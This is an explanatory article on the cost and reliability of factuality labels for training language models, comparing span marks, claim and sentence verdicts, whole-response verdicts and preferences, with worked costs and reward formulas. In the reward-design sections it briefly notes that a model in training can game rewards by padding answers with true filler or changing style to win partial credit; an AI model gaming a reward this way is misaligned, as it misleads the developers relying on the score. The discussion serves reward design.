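# The cost and reliability of marking factual errors by span, compared with labelling whole responses

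## Four kinds of factuality label and what training does with them

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that often mixes true and false statements. Developers can make false statements less common with further training. They collect the model's answers, have people or other models judge their accuracy, and adjust the model towards what the judges approved. Each recorded judgment is a label, and labels differ in how much text they cover. An annotator may pick the more accurate of two whole answers, or mark three wrong words in one answer.

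The choice of how detailed to make factuality labels depends on how much annotator time or computation each label takes, whether a second annotator would produce the same label, and how much more accurate the labels make the model. Marking errors in detail may add little to the time that careful reading already takes. It is far from clear whether finer labels improve accuracy more. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five published training methods, built on labels of several kinds, and could not reproduce any of them in full.

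### One answer, labelled four ways

The answer below is invented, and so is its subject. A user has asked a model who the chemist Ada Renn was.

> Ada Renn was a British chemist, born in 1874 in Leeds. She studied at the University of Manchester and graduated in 1899. In 1904 she joined a dye works in Huddersfield, where she ran the testing laboratory. There she developed a method for measuring arsenic in dyes. She published the method in 1911 and won the Copley Medal. She retired in 1938 and died in York in 1951.

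A reference article on Renn gives her year of birth as 1878. It does not mention prizes, but the Royal Society, which awards the Copley Medal, lists no winner named Renn. The answer has six sentences and 68 words. It makes 15 claims, or single statements that someone could check. The first sentence has four (British, chemist, the year, the town), and the next five have two, three, one, two and three. Two of the 15 claims are false, the year of birth and the medal, and the other 13 are true and appear in the article.

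A preference pair needs two answers. Call the answer above A, and suppose the model also wrote an answer B in which four of six sentences contain an error.

| Label | What the annotator does | What it records about answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | Reads A and B, picks the more accurate | A is better than B |
| Whole-response verdict | Decides whether A contains any error | A contains an error |
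| Sentence verdict | Judges each sentence | Sentences 1 and 5 are wrong, the other four right |
| Claim verdict | Splits A into claims, judges each | 2 of 15 claims are wrong |
| Free span | Marks the wrong words, choosing where each mark starts and ends | "born in 1874" (words 7 to 9) and "won the Copley Medal" (words 55 to 58) |

Sentence and claim verdicts are one type because both judge a unit set in advance, whereas the annotator chooses where a span starts and ends. Preferences and whole-response verdicts are both response-level labels because each gives one judgment for the entire text.

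A preference label doesn't show whether A has any errors, because it would be the same if A were flawless. The whole-response verdict shows that something is wrong, but an answer with one error gets the same mark as an answer with fifteen.

Labelling whole sentences locates errors only roughly. It also marks as false four true claims (British, chemist, Leeds, published in 1911) that share a sentence with a false one. Labelling each claim separately avoids this. *FActScore* (2023), a widely used method for scoring long answers, splits an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. Answer A would score 13 out of 15, or 87%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, explains that with the smaller unit, annotators also don't have to use the subjective label "partly supported". That label accurately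 describes A's fifth sentence.

The number 15 depends on how the text is split into claims, however. "Born in 1874 in Leeds" could count as one claim or two. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average biography yielded 20.2 claims under one splitting method and 32.9 under another. A price or error rate per claim therefore means little unless we know which method was used.

Spans carry the most detail, but annotators find it hard to agree on their exact boundaries. One person marks "born in 1874" and another marks only "1874". In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) stored each mark as an error category, a start and an end, then converted the marks to sentence labels, counting a sentence as wrong if a marked span touched it. If annotators have marked every error, a developer can work out the sentence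 verdicts, the whole-response verdict and, with marks on both answers, a preference, but can't recover the spans from the preference. If the instructions let annotators mark only the errors that strike them, unmarked text may not have been checked, and a sentence verdict derived from it may be wrong.

### How a preference pair enters training

A language model can learn from a preference pair in two ways. The older method first trains a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model learned from comparisons, so that the difference between two answers' scores gave the log odds that a person would prefer the first. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

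Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, which has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The difference of their logarithms, $h(y)$, is positive when training has made the answer more likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The function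 $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset of pairs, $\mathcal{D}$. Before the first update the two models are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both answers and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. An update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the largest effect from pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

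In the Renn pair, A is the preferred answer, $y_w$, despite its errors. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per sentence. DPO acts on every term, so training encourages the incorrect sentence in A that says Renn was born in 1874 and discourages the two true sentences in B. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Mask-DPO*.

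Their remedy is a mask that deletes terms from the sum, dropping wrong sentences from the preferred answer and correct sentences from the rejected one. In the Renn pair, this leaves four true sentences to encourage and four false ones to discourage. Gu and colleagues also use the sentence verdicts to build the pair. They sample several answers to each question, score each by its share of correct sentences (4/6 for A, 2/6 for B), and take the highest and the lowest, so nobody has to compare whole answers. The mask is still coarse, because it discards the four true claims in A's sentences 1 and 5 along with the false ones.

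### How verdicts become rewards

A whole-response verdict can serve as a reward on its own. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The verifier is a language model that reads the whole answer beside retrieved web documents in one pass, without splitting it into claims. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward, minus the group average and divided by the group's standard deviation, is its "advantage", which determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and how strongly. If two of eight answers about Renn pass, each of those gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

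Answer A is a failure, so all 68 of its words get −0.58, "Huddersfield" as much as "1874". This is worse when errors are sparse. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how sparse they were on a financial question-answering test, counting tokens, the words and word pieces that a model writes one at a time. Wrong tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, yet 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one response with an error. Most of the penalty in a failed answer therefore falls on text with no errors.

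Chen and colleagues defend the crude 0-or-1 reward. They argue that a model in training will learn to raise a partial-credit score by changing its style, which a 0-or-1 reward avoids by giving no partial credit. They also rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model to keep correct answers about as probable as they were before training. The argument is reasonable, but only training results can show whether it is right.

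Training can also use the same kind of verdict without sampling new responses. FactAlign, one of the methods Amatya and colleagues reran, uses a loss called KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad mark on each response. FactAlign adds a second term that does the same for each sentence.

Sentence verdicts can also become a dense reward, one that arrives after each segment of the answer and not once at the end. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each type of error and gave the token at position $t$ the reward

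$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} R_{\phi_k}(x, y, j)\, \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k) \;-\; \beta \big[\log P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log P_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

There are $K$ reward models, and the $k$-th, with parameters $\phi_k$, divides answer $y$ to prompt $x$ into $L_k$ segments. $R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j)$ is its score for segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the developer gives to that model's type of error. $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ is 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, so a score is added only where a segment ends. The last term penalises drift from the starting model. In it, $a_t$ is the token just written, and $s_t$ is the prompt and all the text before that token. $P_\theta$ and $P_{\theta_{\text{init}}}$ are the token's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model,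 and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

For factual errors, each segment was a sentence, the score was +1 or −1, and the weight was 0.5. If the reward model judged every sentence of A correctly, the six sentences would earn −0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so the penalties would now fall on the right sentences. But the total would be +1, and adding a seventh true sentence, however dull, would raise it to +1.5. Li and colleagues object that fixed positive rewards can teach a model to pad in this way.

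BALTO tries to remove the incentive and also penalises smaller pieces of text. Its evaluator checks claims, then narrows each failed claim to the tokens responsible, so in "born in 1874" only the year is penalised. If it cannot isolate the error, it penalises the whole claim. Each wrong token gets −1, and the supported tokens evenly split a positive total equal in size to the penalties, so the scores within an answer sum to zero. With five wrong tokens and 50 supported ones, each supported token would get +0.1. An answer with no errors gets no reward or penalty from this source, so safe filler is not rewarded.

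### How spans become new pairs

Span marks can be used in any of these schemes, and unlike the coarser labels, they can also identify what a model should rewrite. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons. The model that wrote the answer then revised it from left to right, one disliked span per step. Each version and the next form a preference pair, with the later version as the winner.

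Answer A would yield two pairs, one changing 1874 to 1878 and the other removing the medal. Each pair isolates one correction, and the text before the edit cancels out of the DPO loss because both versions share it. CH-Wang and colleagues report that training with plain DPO on such near-identical pairs could break down badly, and they used a variant of the loss designed for them. Their annotators also judged answers in general, not only for accuracy. To fix a factual error such as a wrong year, the rewriting model needs the right year from the annotator's note or the source document. Otherwise, it may replace one wrong date with another.

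### Unsupported or false

So far, "wrong" has meant either unsupported or false. A claim is unsupported if the supplied document does not back it up, and false if it does not match the facts. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from failures of factuality by what the text is checked against. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, while failures of factuality concern established knowledge of the world. Many authors use "hallucination" for both, so a dataset's name is a poor guide to what its annotators judged.

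Answer A shows the difference between an unsupported claim and a false one. The article contradicts the 1874 date but doesn't mention the medal, so a person with only the article can call the medal claim unsupported but needs the Royal Society's list to call it false. If the article also left out where Renn died, "Died in York" would be unsupported but still true. The answer would then have three claims that the article doesn't support, of which two are false.

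In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of the question matters. Human annotators labelled short answers for factual correctness and could consult outside sources when the reference answer did not settle a point. Language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. On 300 answers written by one small model, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), was 0.306 when it was prompted to judge support from the reference and 0.779 when it was prompted to judge factual correctness. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 110 answers that the human annotator had passed, compared with 20 under the second.

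Some of that gain is expected, because the second prompt used the same question the annotators had answered. Claude Opus 4.7 moved only from 0.712 to 0.764 on the same answers, so models differ in how they interpret the first prompt. The references were also short answers to quiz-like questions, which support far fewer claims than a full article would. Still, a gap that large between prompts can obscure most differences between kinds of label.

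The choice also affects the cost of labelling. Checking support means reading one document, while checking truth can mean a search for every claim that the document leaves open. The training methods above don't all use the same criterion. Wu and colleagues put "incorrect or unverifiable" facts, judged against supplied passages, into one category, and Li and colleagues also group unsupported claims with contradicted ones. Chen and colleagues' verifier checks only for contradictions. Given just the article on Renn, it would fail answer A because of the date. If the date were corrected, the answer would earn the full reward even with the medal left in.

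## What labels cost when people make them

An annotator who labels answer A by span reads it, finds evidence for its claims, judges each claim against that evidence, marks the errors and explains them. The explanation may be an error category, a note, or a link to a page that shows the claim is wrong. An annotator who labels the whole response skips the marking and usually the explaining. How much of the other work remains depends on whether the label is a verdict or a preference.

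| Part of the work | Verdict on A | Preference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Can end at the first error | Covers two answers |
| Finding evidence | Can end at the first error | Covers two answers |
| Judging | Can end at the first error | Covers two answers, then weighs them |
| Marking | None | None |
| Explaining | None | None, or a short reason |

An annotator who needs only a verdict on A can check its claims in order and stop at the third, the year of birth, leaving twelve unchecked. For a careful preference, the annotator has to check both answers almost to the end to know that A has fewer errors than B, which is more work than checking A alone and marking its errors. In practice, preferences take little work partly because an annotator can give one without checking anything.

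### Two direct comparisons

Wu and colleagues paid the same 15 crowd workers to do both kinds of labelling. They chose them after reviewing about 70 entries to a qualification test. Each question came with a human-written response and Wikipedia passages containing the answer.

For the detailed task, a worker saw one model output, marked every error in it and chose a category for each. If a fact contradicted the passages, the worker also entered the number of the passage sentence that showed the contradiction. The worker then marked any passage sentences whose content the output should have included, and rewrote the output to fix everything. For the preference task, a worker saw four outputs to the same question and compared them in six pairs, without marking anything. Either task took about six minutes. Workers earned $1.50 per question, plus $0.30 if there were three or more passages to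 read. This averaged $1.65 per question, or $16.50 an hour.

The detailed task took four times as long per output as the preference task. Some of that time went on rewriting, which a developer who only wants marks can leave out. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), a user study of machine translation, concluded that marking errors took "several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort" than correcting them. The difference in total time can hardly be that large, since people have to read the translation in both cases, but the finding does suggest that rewriting took up a large part of the six minutes.

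Six minutes may also be too low an estimate for factual errors. Workers did not have to check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant or repetitive, and only 24% of their error marks concerned facts. A full factual check of the same outputs would have covered more text.

Labelling about 2,850 training questions cost roughly $4,700 for each task. After Wu and colleagues dropped the ties, the preference task yielded 14,981 usable pairs, at 31 cents a pair. The detailed task yielded 5,011 sentence verdicts on factual accuracy. These cost 94 cents each if the whole sum is assigned to them, though it also covered some 15,400 verdicts on relevance. The 31-cent figure makes the preference pairs look slightly cheaper than they are, because the six comparisons among four outputs overlap. If a worker prefers the first output to the second and the second to the third, comparing the first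 with the third adds little information.

CH-Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison, giving annotators two responses per item whether or not they highlighted passages. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about individual restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and a small Llama model wrote two responses to each question. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, then chose the better response and said why. This took 455 seconds per pair of responses, excluding outliers such as long breaks, compared with 419 seconds for a preference alone.

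The difference is 36 seconds, or 9%. Going by the dataset's averages, an annotator made about ten highlights per comparison and ticked nearly four reasons for each. That leaves about three and a half seconds per highlight, which is too little time to drag across a passage, read a list of some twenty reasons and tick four of them. Either the marking replaced some of the thinking that annotators otherwise did before choosing, or the two timings came from different people or different items. CH-Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they do not describe how they ran the preference-only condition. The 9% is therefore weak evidence of how long a mark takes, and better evidence that annotators spend most of their time reading two long responses and thinking about them.

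Their marks also average about 79 words each, which is more than the whole of answer A. Annotators had instructions to skim the source document, and factual error was only one of 19 listed reasons for disliking a passage. Deciding whether "1874" is right will take longer than deciding that a paragraph is wordy.

#### The ninefold saving per pair

CH-Wang and colleagues also claim that their protocol is more than nine times faster per preference pair. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages in each of the two responses they compared, and each rewritten passage gives one new pair. Together with the annotator's own preference between the responses, this gives 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs in 455 seconds, or 44 seconds per pair instead of 419.

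The arithmetic is right, but the pairs it compares are not equivalent. People judged only one of the 10.4 pairs. The other 9.4 come from the model's rewrites, and no annotator confirmed that those were improvements. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs and concede that a rewriting step may not improve the response. They did not use the human preference when they trained on the rewrites, so the count should be 9.4 and the saving 8.7-fold. Training on about a fifth of the rewritten pairs also worked nearly as well as training on all of them, which suggests that the extra pairs add much less than the first ones.

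The number of pairs also depends on how bad the responses are. If annotators marked only factual errors, the item would give at least seven pairs, because A has two errors and B has at least four. If the model improved until only 1% of its claims were false, two responses with 15 claims each would contain 0.3 errors on average. The item would then give 1.3 pairs in 455 seconds, or 350 seconds a pair, and the ninefold saving would shrink to about 1.2-fold. Annotators with less to mark would finish somewhat sooner, but they would still have to read everything.

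### When the annotator needs evidence

Both studies gave annotators the source text, but many developers want to check answers that have no agreed source. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a dataset for testing automatic fact-checkers, reports that a fully focused annotator needed more than four hours to check an answer of about 400 words and 20 sentences. Collecting evidence took the largest part of that time, especially on unfamiliar topics. At that pace, answer A would take at least 41 minutes based on its 68 words, or 72 minutes based on its six sentences.

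In the more recent *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues hired a Japanese annotation firm to check 1,952 claims from model answers. Three annotators judged every claim independently, taking 294 hours in total, or three minutes per judgment. The firm charged $2.50 per judgment, or about $50 an hour, which presumably includes its overheads. The average answer had 11.3 claims, so checking one took a single annotator about 34 minutes and cost $28, or about $85 with all three annotators.

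Those three minutes don't include searching the web, so an annotator who also had to search would take longer. A program had already run a search for each claim and kept up to ten pages from an approved list of sites. The annotator opened the pages in order, stopped when one settled the claim, and recorded the link and the passage. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDFs because reading documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much.

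Some claims also cost more to label than others because they take longer to check. A page near the top of the list may confirm that Renn studied at Manchester. The claim about the medal is harder to check, because a page that doesn't mention the medal doesn't show that the claim is false, and the annotator may go through all ten pages before giving up. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 29% of the claims were labelled "not enough information". If unsupported claims count as errors, as they do in some of the training methods, the developer pays for these slow cases too.

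At the low end, *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) reports that annotation took three to five minutes per paragraph. Three freelancers with fact-checking experience judged every atomic fact and earned $2 per paragraph. For a paragraph with as many claims as answer A, that would be 12 to 20 seconds per claim, which leaves little time for searching.

The following table applies the published rates to one pass over answer A, treating A as a typical item for the two studies that report a price per output or paragraph.

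| Source | Task | Time for A | Price for A | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merging Facts* | Judge each claim in a paragraph | 3 to 5 min | $2.00 | $24 to $40 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mark and correct errors, using supplied passages | 6 min | $1.65 | $16.50 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Judge each claim, using web pages found in advance | 45 min | $37.50 | about $50 |
| *Factcheck-Bench* | Split the answer into claims, search the web, judge | 41 to 72 min | – | – |

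The price of labelling the same 68 words varies about twentyfold, far more than any difference between marking errors and not marking them. Even if marking an error took half a minute, which is a generous estimate, Answer A's two marks would add one minute to the 45. Niwa and colleagues collected such marks, and the three minutes already include the time for them. When a claim was false, the annotator highlighted the smallest stretch of text whose correction would make it true.

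If B also has 15 claims, checking both answers at three minutes a claim takes an hour and a half and costs $75 for a single preference. Few developers will pay that, so annotators who compare long factual answers usually have far less time. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on such answers, an AI system with fact-checking tools made the known correct choice more often than people did. The paper suggests time limits and fatigue as likely causes, and cites earlier evidence that people notice fewer errors in a response that sounds confident. An annotator paid a dollar or two for a preference has probably not checked the evidence, so the low price should not count as a saving from using a coarser label.

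### Timings from machine translation

Machine translation researchers have timed annotation more carefully, because the organisers of the field's yearly competitions spend a lot on human evaluation. Annotators see the original sentence beside the translation, so they have little evidence to look for. Most of their work is reading, judging, marking and explaining, so these studies help separate the time taken by marking and explaining from the rest.

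In direct assessment, the annotator scores a translation from 0 to 100 without marking errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks each error, rates it as minor or major, and assigns it to a category such as terminology or style. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator marks errors and rates their severity without categorizing them, then gives the translation an overall score.

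Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, timed MQM and ESA on the same English-to-German translations. The median time per segment (about 18 words on average) was 38 seconds for MQM and 29 for ESA. Averaging the annotators' individual medians gave 49 and 34 seconds. MQM also needs trained specialists, whom they paid double. With that higher pay and the averaged times, an MQM segment costs nearly three times as much as an ESA segment. Different people used the two protocols, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the task, but it suggests that naming the type of error, as MQM requires, costs more than marking where it is. A developer who only cares about factual errors doesn't need most of MQM's error categories.

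Kocmi and colleagues did not time direct assessment, but they call it "anecdotally and intuitively much faster" than MQM and say that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much per segment. The tenfold figure is an estimate, and part of it reflects the higher pay of specialists.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators mark errors under MQM and, separately, pick the better of two translations. They estimate in a footnote, without giving timings, that plain preferences save about a third. MQM therefore costs about 50% more than a preference, well above the 9% from CH-Wang and colleagues. The translators had to classify each error, and the passages were short, averaging 32 words for one language pair and 72 for the other, so marking made up a larger share of the work.

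In two further experiments, giving annotators error marks to start from saved little time, which suggests that most of the work is reading the translation and deciding whether something is wrong with it. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, filled in marks with GPT-4 and let annotators edit them. The finished translations had 1.6 marks per segment instead of 0.5, but the time per segment only fell from 58 seconds to 52. Their headline figure, a drop from 71 seconds to 31 per marked error, is due more to the larger number of marks than to faster work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that going over translations that already had marks took 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese to English, and 2% less for English to German.

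The time per marked error is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how many errors the text contains. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) had ten bilingual speakers use ESA in two different interfaces. An item took an average of 124 seconds in one and 145 in the other, or 41 and 47 seconds per marked error, with wide margins of uncertainty. The best of the three translation systems made less than one error per item and the worst made about seven. Annotators also spend time reading translations that have no errors, and the average time per error includes that time.

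Annotators can also be faster because they miss errors. Kocmi and colleagues planted nonsense words in some translations to check whether annotators were paying attention. MQM annotators marked 76% of the planted errors, and ESA annotators only 56%. ESA annotators could still lower the overall score, which was good enough for ranking translation systems but isn't for training on spans if the developer treats unmarked text as correct. The timed annotators marked about half an error per segment under both protocols, whereas the specialists in the original competition had marked 3.4 on the same material. Differences in strictness may explain some of this gap, but a developer who wants every error marked should allow more than 30 or 40 seconds per segment.

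### What stopping early saves

If marking an error takes seconds and checking a claim takes minutes, labelling the whole response saves time mainly because the annotator can stop at the first error. The amount of time saved depends on how often the model is wrong.

Suppose that an answer has $N$ claims and each is false with probability $p$, independently of the others. The checker takes them in order and stops at the first false one. Check number $k+1$ only happens if the first $k$ claims were all true, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Adding these up gives the average number of checks:

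$$E = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (1-p)^k = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

Answer A has an error rate of 2 in 15, close to the 13% of claims that Niwa and colleagues' annotators found to be false. For 15-claim answers with the same error rate as Answer A, a verdict takes 6.6 checks on average, compared with 14 at an error rate of 1%.

| Share of claims that are false | Answers with no error | Average checks for a verdict | Same, if the checker always guesses an error first |
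|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 15 | 12% | 6.6 of 15 | 2.6 of 15 |
| 5% | 46% | 10.7 of 15 | 7.5 of 15 |
| 1% | 86% | 14.0 of 15 | 13.0 of 15 |

At $2.50 a check, a verdict on the whole answer costs about $17 at the highest of these error rates, against $37.50 for judging every claim. At a 1% error rate, the verdict costs $35, which saves very little. The checker can stop at the first error but has to go through all 15 claims to pass a clean answer, so the saving shrinks as better models write more clean answers.

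An experienced checker would start with the claims more likely to be wrong, checking dates and prizes before someone's profession. The last column of the table shows the best case, in which the checker goes straight to an error whenever there is one. This helps a great deal with a bad model but hardly at all with a good one. Real errors also tend to cluster, since confusing two people produces several wrong facts together. For the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more answers with no errors, so the average number of checks goes up and the saving shrinks further.

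Stopping early doesn't make errors cheaper to find, either. Under the same assumptions, a checker goes through $1/p$ claims for every error found, whether or not they finish the answer. At answer A's error rate, that is 7.5 checks per error, which take about 22 minutes and cost $19. At an error rate of 1%, it is 100 checks, which take five hours and cost $250. Marking where the error is takes only a few seconds more, so a developer who has spent that much would be unwise to skip it. The checker who stops at "born in 1874" can highlight the phrase before moving on, as long as the record shows that nobody has checked the text after it.

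Detailed labelling can also be shortened by checking only part of the answer. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people judge whether long summaries are faithful to their sources, found that annotating part of a summary reduced the workload without loss of accuracy. Someone could check five of answer A's 15 claims in a quarter of an hour and have five verdicts to train on. Those checks could show that the answer contains an error, but not that it is free of errors, because even at an error rate of 1%, the ten unchecked claims have nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one.

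## What labels cost when models make them

Language models can split an answer into claims, look for evidence and judge each claim, as the paid annotators do. The developer pays for model calls and web searches instead of wages, and has to wait for the results.

### How a pipeline checks an answer

A model first splits the answer into claims, an approach *FActScore* established in 2023. A simple splitter would produce the claim "She published the method in 1911" from answer A's fifth sentence. Nobody can check that claim on its own because it doesn't identify the woman or the method.

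Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that FActScore leaves pronouns such as "she" in the claims it extracts. This does little harm if the evidence is the subject's own Wikipedia article, but a search query has to name the person. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) adds a step that rewrites each claim to resolve vague references, and another that decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

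VeriScore, the method of Song, Kim and Iyyer, needs neither step. Its extraction model sees up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can write "Ada Renn published a method for measuring arsenic in dyes in 1911" directly. It is also instructed to skip opinions, advice and fiction. Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments, though they were choosing the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. Padding also raises the cost, because each extra claim needs its own search and verdict. SAFE turned one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that the museum is a place.

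SAFE and VeriScore both search Google. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. It is cheap partly because its verifier reads only the snippets, whereas Niwa and colleagues' annotators opened the pages.

The verifier then decides whether the search results support the claim. VeriScore originally had separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims. But when people judged 320 claims against the search results, they found only 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, so Song, Kim and Iyyer merged the two labels into "unsupported". An "unsupported" label therefore usually means that the search results were inconclusive, not that the claim is false.

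### Counting the calls

Suppose an answer has $s$ sentences and $n$ claims. The pipeline makes one extraction call per sentence, then $c$ model calls and $q$ searches per claim. The totals are

$$\text{model calls} = s + cn, \qquad \text{searches} = qn$$

For VeriScore, $c$ and $q$ are both 1. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, which means 37 model calls and 23 searches. Processing it takes about 100 seconds. Answer A, with 6 sentences and 15 claims, needs 21 model calls and 15 searches, or about a minute at the same pace. Adding SAFE's rewriting and relevance steps raises $c$ to 3 and Answer A's model calls to 51. If a model also writes the search queries, each search adds another call.

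VeriScore itself would split answer A into fewer claims, about 11, because each of its claims describes one event or state together with its time and place. Labelling the answer would then take 17 model calls and 11 searches. These larger claims cost less to label but locate errors less precisely, since the wrong year of birth would also cause the birthplace, Leeds, to be marked false.

| Design | Model calls for A | Searches for A |
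|---|---|---|
| VeriScore's steps, 15 small claims | 21 | 15 |
| VeriScore's steps, 11 larger claims | 17 | 11 |
| Same with SAFE's two extra steps, 15 small claims | 51 | 15 or more |
| VeriFastScore | 1 | 6 |
| One verdict on the whole answer, cached documents | 1 | 0 during training |

The last row shows the 0-or-1 reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues. Before training, they used a reference answer to each prompt to search Google and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a simple retriever picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages for the verifier. The pipeline never searches for a claim that appears only in the model's answer, such as Renn's medal.

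### Prices and running times

In 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer estimated that the fixed instructions for SAFE's two extra steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims with GPT-4, or 26 cents for answer A's 15 claims. This excludes the cost of the claims themselves and any context. Processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes, or 21 seconds per claim, compared with three minutes for Niwa and colleagues' annotators.

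Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more complete comparison in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. They scored 50 responses with FActScore, VeriScore and their own method, KLCF, which does no searching during training. All three used 14-billion-parameter models on two H100 GPUs. The table gives averages per response.

| Method | Time, one request at a time | Time, requests in parallel | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written |
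|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 55,700 | 5,700 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 335,900 | 3,400 |
| KLCF | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,500 | 900 |

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports totals for GPT-4o that imply prices of $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those rates, the token counts above imply that VeriScore would cost roughly $1.73 per response and FActScore 36 cents, plus any search fees. Both run about one search per claim, so dividing by the number of searches gives roughly 5.3 cents per claim for VeriScore and 0.7 cents for FActScore.

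Labelling fifteen claims like those in answer A would therefore cost about 80 cents with VeriScore or 11 cents with FActScore, compared with $37.50 for one of Niwa and colleagues' annotators. Even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten, the models would be much cheaper, although the comparison assumes that their labels are good enough to use. Nearly all of VeriScore's cost is for input text, so shortening the prompts and evidence would save far more than shortening the verdicts.

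Model prices go out of date quickly. *VERISCORE* used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs the same three stages with GPT-5. A developer can estimate today's cost by multiplying the call and token counts in these papers by current prices.

### Why checking slows reinforcement learning

DPO can use a slow verifier because the developer can label all the responses before training starts. For their DPO data in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of about 4,000 prompts. The work of checking these roughly 40,000 responses can be spread across many machines and several days.

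In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses at every step, so nobody can check them in advance. Li, Wang and colleagues used 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, which makes 512 responses per step. If every response resembled answer A, VeriScore would need 10,752 model calls and 7,680 searches before each update. Checking the responses one after another, at a minute each, would take about eight and a half hours.

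Running the checks in parallel brings this down to minutes, but they still take up most of each training step. With FActScore as the reward, Li, Wang and colleagues report 35 seconds per step for writing the responses, 1,056 seconds for scoring them and 50 seconds for everything else, so scoring took 93% of the time. If the same training run includes tasks with fast rewards, such as mathematics, scoring delays those too.

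### Faster checks

The simplest remedy is to send requests in parallel. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rebuilt VeriScore so that it extracts claims from all the sentences in one batch, runs the searches without waiting for each to return, and then judges all the claims in another batch. With a pool of Llama 70B models handling the requests, the average time per response fell from two minutes to under five seconds. In Li, Wang and colleagues' test, parallel requests made VeriScore about 21 times faster. KLCF was only about five times faster than VeriScore when both ran in parallel, so a developer with a slow pipeline should try parallel requests before redesigning it.

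Sending requests in parallel saves time but not computation, because the number of calls stays the same. The developer also pays for every check, even if one of the first fails and the rest could have been skipped. Checking in small batches would be a compromise.

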